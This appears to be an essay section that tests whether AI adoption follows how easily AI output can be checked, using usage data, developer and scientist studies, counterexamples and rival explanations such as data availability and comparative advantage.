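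Management jobs are among those with the highest AI adoption, even though chief executives score low on the training index because their results are subjective and their setting is hard to simulate. This is weaker evidence against the thesis than it seems, because managers may mostly be using Claude for other work, such as writing or analysis. Managers made up 23% of the people in a survey of Claude users that Anthropic linked to its logs, but management tasks made up only 4% of sessions.

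Even a close match between verifiability and deployment would not show that verifiability was the cause. A single underlying factor accounts for 69% of the variation in the eight ratings, so tasks that are easy to verify usually also have quick feedback and a setting that a computer can simulate. Separating the effects of these traits would require many tasks that have one trait but not the others.

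### How much people hand over

Figures on delegation are harder to find than figures on use. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that 77% of business use of Claude through its API was automated, compared with about half of use on the Claude website. The API lets a company's own software call Claude, and "automated" means that the user asks for a finished result and contributes little along the way. API customers used Claude more for coding and for office and administrative tasks than website users did.

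This may explain part of the clerical puzzle. If a company builds a program that sends every invoice to Claude, the clerk who used to process them never opens a chatbot, so would not report using one. A survey of workers would miss some of the most complete automation.

Anthropic (2026) found that collaborative use grew slightly between November 2025 and February 2026, both on the website and through the API, so delegation has not simply risen as models have improved. The trade publication PPC Land describes one API use with little human presence, in which Claude monitors market positions and proposes investments. As the thesis would predict, this use is in a field where success can be measured objectively and quickly. But the measure is very noisy, because a bad trading strategy can make money for months.

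The June report rates how much Claude decides for itself on a scale from 1 to 5. Calculations and translations score lowest, while apps, games and presentations score highest. A sum has only one right answer, so Claude has nothing to decide, however little anyone reviews the result. The low score for calculations is therefore not evidence that people don't trust AI with them.

The median conversation that produces a blog post takes 13 rounds of discussion in Anthropic's chat and office products, but the median Claude Code session that produces one contains a single human prompt. The requests are similar, and a blog post is no easier to check in one product than in the other. With the same model, Claude also had more autonomy in Claude Code across all kinds of output. People's habits and the design of the tool therefore affect how much they delegate, even when the output is equally easy to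 check. Claude Code may attract people who are keener to delegate.

In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed over half a million ChatGPT messages from 1,819 academic scientists. For the average scientist, more than half of the messages were about reading or writing. On average, the scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests, and more often when a request called for greater expertise. They may have checked many of the other answers outside the chat, by running the code or opening the cited paper, so they accepted at most about two-thirds of the answers unchecked.

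Anthropic's own staff delegate far more than most people. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026, interactive AI agents there worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Instead, they build tools to monitor the agents. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that 80% of the delays in Claude sessions at the company come from agents waiting for a person. Some of those agents are waiting for a decision or a missing fact rather than for someone to check their work.

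### Programming, the strongest case

The thesis should hold best in programming, where code either compiles or doesn't, tests run in seconds, and a team can usually undo a bad change. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer gave them a year to use AI to double the number of pull requests each engineer completed. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues normally review before it joins the main version.

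The company reached the target in the tenth month. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and estimated the general trend from developers whose AI use hadn't changed. Output rose by about 12% when a developer first used AI and doubled after about nine months of use. With the strictest adjustment for the general trend, the gain was about 50%. The code changes also got larger, so developers were not just splitting their work into smaller pieces to meet the target.

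Reviewers could not keep up as the number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold. The company relied more on AI reviewers, and the share of pull requests they examined rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human fell from 39% to 21%.

The total number of pull requests grew so much that these percentages don't show how the counts changed. By a rough calculation, humans commented on about 1.7 times as many pull requests as before, so they did more careful reviewing in total, but about nine times as many went through with no human review.

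The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, which suggests that quality didn't collapse. But this measure is crude because it misses defects that nobody has noticed yet and those that developers fix without undoing the original change. Bug-fix pull requests grew 2.6-fold per developer, while all pull requests grew 1.8-fold. He and colleagues could not tell whether the bugs were old or came from the new AI-written code. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature, which is mildly reassuring.

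At this company, deployment partly drove changes in checking, whereas the thesis is that good checks lead to deployment. Management ordered more output, human review became the bottleneck, and the company then changed how it checked. The AI reviewers that took over are not strict checkers like Lean, and nobody has published their false acceptance rate. It is plausible that the company would not have risked this without tests and an easy way to undo mistakes, but the study doesn't compare well-tested code with poorly tested code. AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 and by a statistically uncertain 12% in older ones. This difference would help the thesis if the newer repositories also have better tests, but they differ in their technology as well.

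The figures also come from a single company that was enthusiastic about AI and put no limit on spending, so He and colleagues treat them as an upper bound for the industry.

### More code, but not many more releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. They matched developers who adopted AI tools with similar ones who hadn't, and measured commits, which are saved changes to code. Autocomplete raised commits by 40%. With interactive agents as well, the total gain was 140%, and with autonomous agents it was 180%. But developers started only 50% more projects and made 30% more releases, according to MIT Sloan.

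Demirer and colleagues explain the difference with a weak-link model, in which AI and human effort both go into a release and one is a poor replacement for the other. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where 0 means one input can't replace the other at all. Suppose coding and human effort matter equally at the start. In the standard formula, raising coding by 180% while human effort stays the same then raises output by about 24%. Unlimited coding would raise it by only 26%.

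Some of the human work is checking, but people also have to decide what to build, coordinate with colleagues and find customers. On four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately but total usage did not rise, which suggests that checking isn't the only limit. These apps had already been released, so a lack of checking can't explain why people didn't spend more time on them. More likely, people have only so much time for apps.

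### The backlog in science

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) draws on 15 million Google Gemini conversations, records of more than 2,600 specialized scientific models, and a survey of British and American scientists (637 of them, according to Gamble's 2026 *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*). The scientists reported saving nearly seven hours a week, and nearly half used AI every day. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk.

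Much like a drug candidate waiting for a trial, a hypothesis in a backlog took little effort to propose and has not been checked. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck has moved towards physical experiments and validation, and the scientists also reported spending substantial time verifying AI output. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports that AI is less help in the laboratory. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validating the coming wave of AI-generated ideas the biggest question for science policy.

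The survey supports this conclusion only in part. It relies on scientists' own impressions, about a third reported neither a growing nor a shrinking backlog, and many of the researchers work for Google. Most scientists already had more ideas than time before AI, so a longer list of ideas isn't necessarily a problem. It does harm if scientists can't tell which ideas are worth testing, or if they pick the safe ones, and the survey found a tendency towards safer questions.

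So checking seems to have become more of a bottleneck in experimental science and at the company He and colleagues studied. For software as a whole, the evidence fits a lack of demand at least as well as it fits a checking bottleneck.

Scientists use AI more than people in most other occupations, even though an experiment can take years to show whether an idea was right. They use general chatbots mainly for coding, analysis and preparing manuscripts, where mistakes are easier to find. Many tasks can therefore be quick to check even in an occupation whose results are slow to verify, which is a good reason to test the thesis on tasks instead of jobs.

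### Where AI spread without a formal check

Writing is the most common use of AI among American workers, according to earlier rounds of the survey by Bick and colleagues. No program can certify that an email is tactful. Catalini and colleagues would reply that the sender can judge this in a few seconds, which is a fair answer for emails. Marketing is similar, but a firm can also show two advertisements to different customers and compare the sales.

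The reply is much weaker for explanations, the most common thing Claude produces outside its programming tool. People usually ask for an explanation because they don't know the subject, so they are poor judges of the answer. Anthropic also found that conversations shift at weekends towards emotional support, medical questions and investment advice. Errors in medical and investment advice can be very harmful, and the user may not find out for years. These uses are evidence against the thesis, unless most people treat the answers as a starting point and confirm them elsewhere.

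Call centres are a milder counterexample. A company that uses AI to answer questions about opening hours or lost parcels rarely checks each reply before the customer sees it. It relies more on errors being minor than on catching them, since a wrong answer usually does little harm and the customer can ask for a person.

Personal agents now send email and make purchases for their owners. The owner can ask to approve every action, but then the agent saves much less time. Without approval, the owner finds a mistake only after the email has been sent or the money has left the account. A bank can often reverse a payment, but an email can't be taken back once a colleague has read it. If AI is deployed first where its work is easiest to check, we would expect people to let agents buy groceries well before they let them write to their employers.

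AI-supported military targeting is the most serious counterexample. Armed forces have used AI to help choose targets, although a wrong answer can kill civilians and people dispute how carefully the results were checked. Secrecy also keeps outsiders from measuring the error rate. The difficulty of checking the results may be a reason for an army not to rely on AI, but it did not prevent its use. The people harmed by a mistake have no say in whether an army uses the system, which is the extreme form of the problem that arises when a firm's customers bear the consequences of its errors.

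Mathematics, by contrast, is the easiest field to check, because Lean can verify proofs automatically, but it accounts for little of the total use of AI because few people will pay for a theorem. This isn't strong evidence against the thesis, which is about how readily people use AI for a task, not how many people need that task done. AI companies did turn to mathematics early, though probably more for publicity and training than for sales.

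### Rival explanations

Several other features of work could produce much the same pattern of adoption. The ratings in this table are rough.

| Work | Cheap to check? | Plentiful data? | Errors usually cheap? | Use of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Yes | Yes | Often | Very high |
| Emails and marketing | By eye | Yes | Yes | High |
| Explanations and advice | Often not | Yes | Varies | High |
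| Clerical records | Yes | Often private | Varies | Lower than predicted |
| Formal mathematics | Yes | Little at first | Yes | Small market |
| Hands-on care | Rarely | Little | No | Low |

Programming and hands-on care don't help us choose between the explanations, because all the explanations in the table predict the same result for each. Unfortunately, programming is also the example that supporters of the thesis use most.

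Plentiful data is a strong rival explanation for where AI has been deployed. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) scored about 19,000 tasks on features that include how much data exists and how much of the skill is tacit, meaning hard to put into words. It ranked management, science and engineering as the most exposed, and maintenance, farming and construction as the least. This ranking closely resembles actual adoption, including in management, even though the index doesn't measure verifiability. Plentiful data could also explain why AI is popular for writing, since the internet is full of text. Lean is better evidence for verifiability, because AI became very good at it once developers could train models against the kernel, despite having far less Lean code to learn from than Python or English. But this supports the claim that verifiability helps training, and is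 little evidence of whether firms deploy AI because they can check its work.

Another possibility is that programmers adopted AI first because they build it. Computer and mathematical workers make up about 30% of the respondents in Anthropic's survey of Claude users, compared with 4% of US employment. This overrepresentation would distort any count of what people use Claude for. It less easily explains the results of the national survey, because Bick and colleagues weighted their sample to match the national mix of occupations and still found computing near the top for AI use, along with business and finance.

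The effect of *low stakes* is harder to separate from that of good checks, because either one lowers a firm's expected loss. People use AI for casual explanations, where errors do little harm and checks are poor. AI also helps with the cryptographic code that Microsoft is verifying, where errors do serious harm but proofs are an excellent check. Either feature seems to be enough for people to use AI, so verifiability should matter most where mistakes are serious, and an average over all uses will understate its importance there.

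Regulation and liability explain some of the low figures. Bick and colleagues suggest that AI use may be limited by responsibility for harm in care and safety work, and by privacy rules in clerical work. Workers with a lot of autonomy adopt AI more than the exposure scores predict, perhaps because they don't need anyone's approval. Regulation partly depends on verifiability, because regulators are often strict about work that patients or customers can't judge for themselves. But privacy rules apply to medical records whether or not the work on them is easy to check.

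The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will take decades to spread even if its abilities improve quickly, because people, organisations and institutions change slowly. This fits the experience of a software company that was keen to use AI and needed ten months to double its output. It also fits Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), in which people interviewed at 58 companies said that the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising jobs around it.

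Slow change also explains why AI adoption differs between people who do nearly the same work and between countries, which verifiability can't explain. No task in the US survey has an adoption rate above 70%. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) finds that workplace adoption ranges from under 3% to 25% across 35 European countries, and that skills, training and employees' influence over their work matter as well as the type of job. A spreadsheet formula is just as easy to check in a country with 3% adoption as in one with 25%. Experience seems to matter more than verifiability here, since Bick and colleagues found that people who use AI for one task tend to start using it for others.

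But slow change doesn't explain why AI is adopted for some tasks before others. Comparative advantage is the theory that has explained this best so far. In *Beyond Exposure*, Lindenlaub, Oh and colleagues (2026) estimate how productive workers are for their pay, how productive AI would be at the same tasks and how much AI costs to use. Their index accounts for almost 60% of the differences in adoption between occupations, compared with 14% for exposure alone. This comparison somewhat overstates how well their theory performs, because they infer the cost of using AI from the adoption they want to explain. Their result also doesn't rule out verifiability as an explanation, since the time a worker spends checking AI's work is part of the cost of using it. If checking turned out to be most of that cost, their result would be strong evidence that AI is deployed first where its work is easiest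 to check.

A direct test would add automatic checks while keeping the data, users, law and management the same. For example, a company could add automatic tests to half of its repositories, chosen at random, and see whether developers then handed more of the coding in that half to AI. Heumann's rebuilt shooter, which AI agents worked on before and after it had an automatic check, is the closest case so far. But it was one hobby project with no comparison group, and its owner had handed over nearly all of the coding before the check existed.
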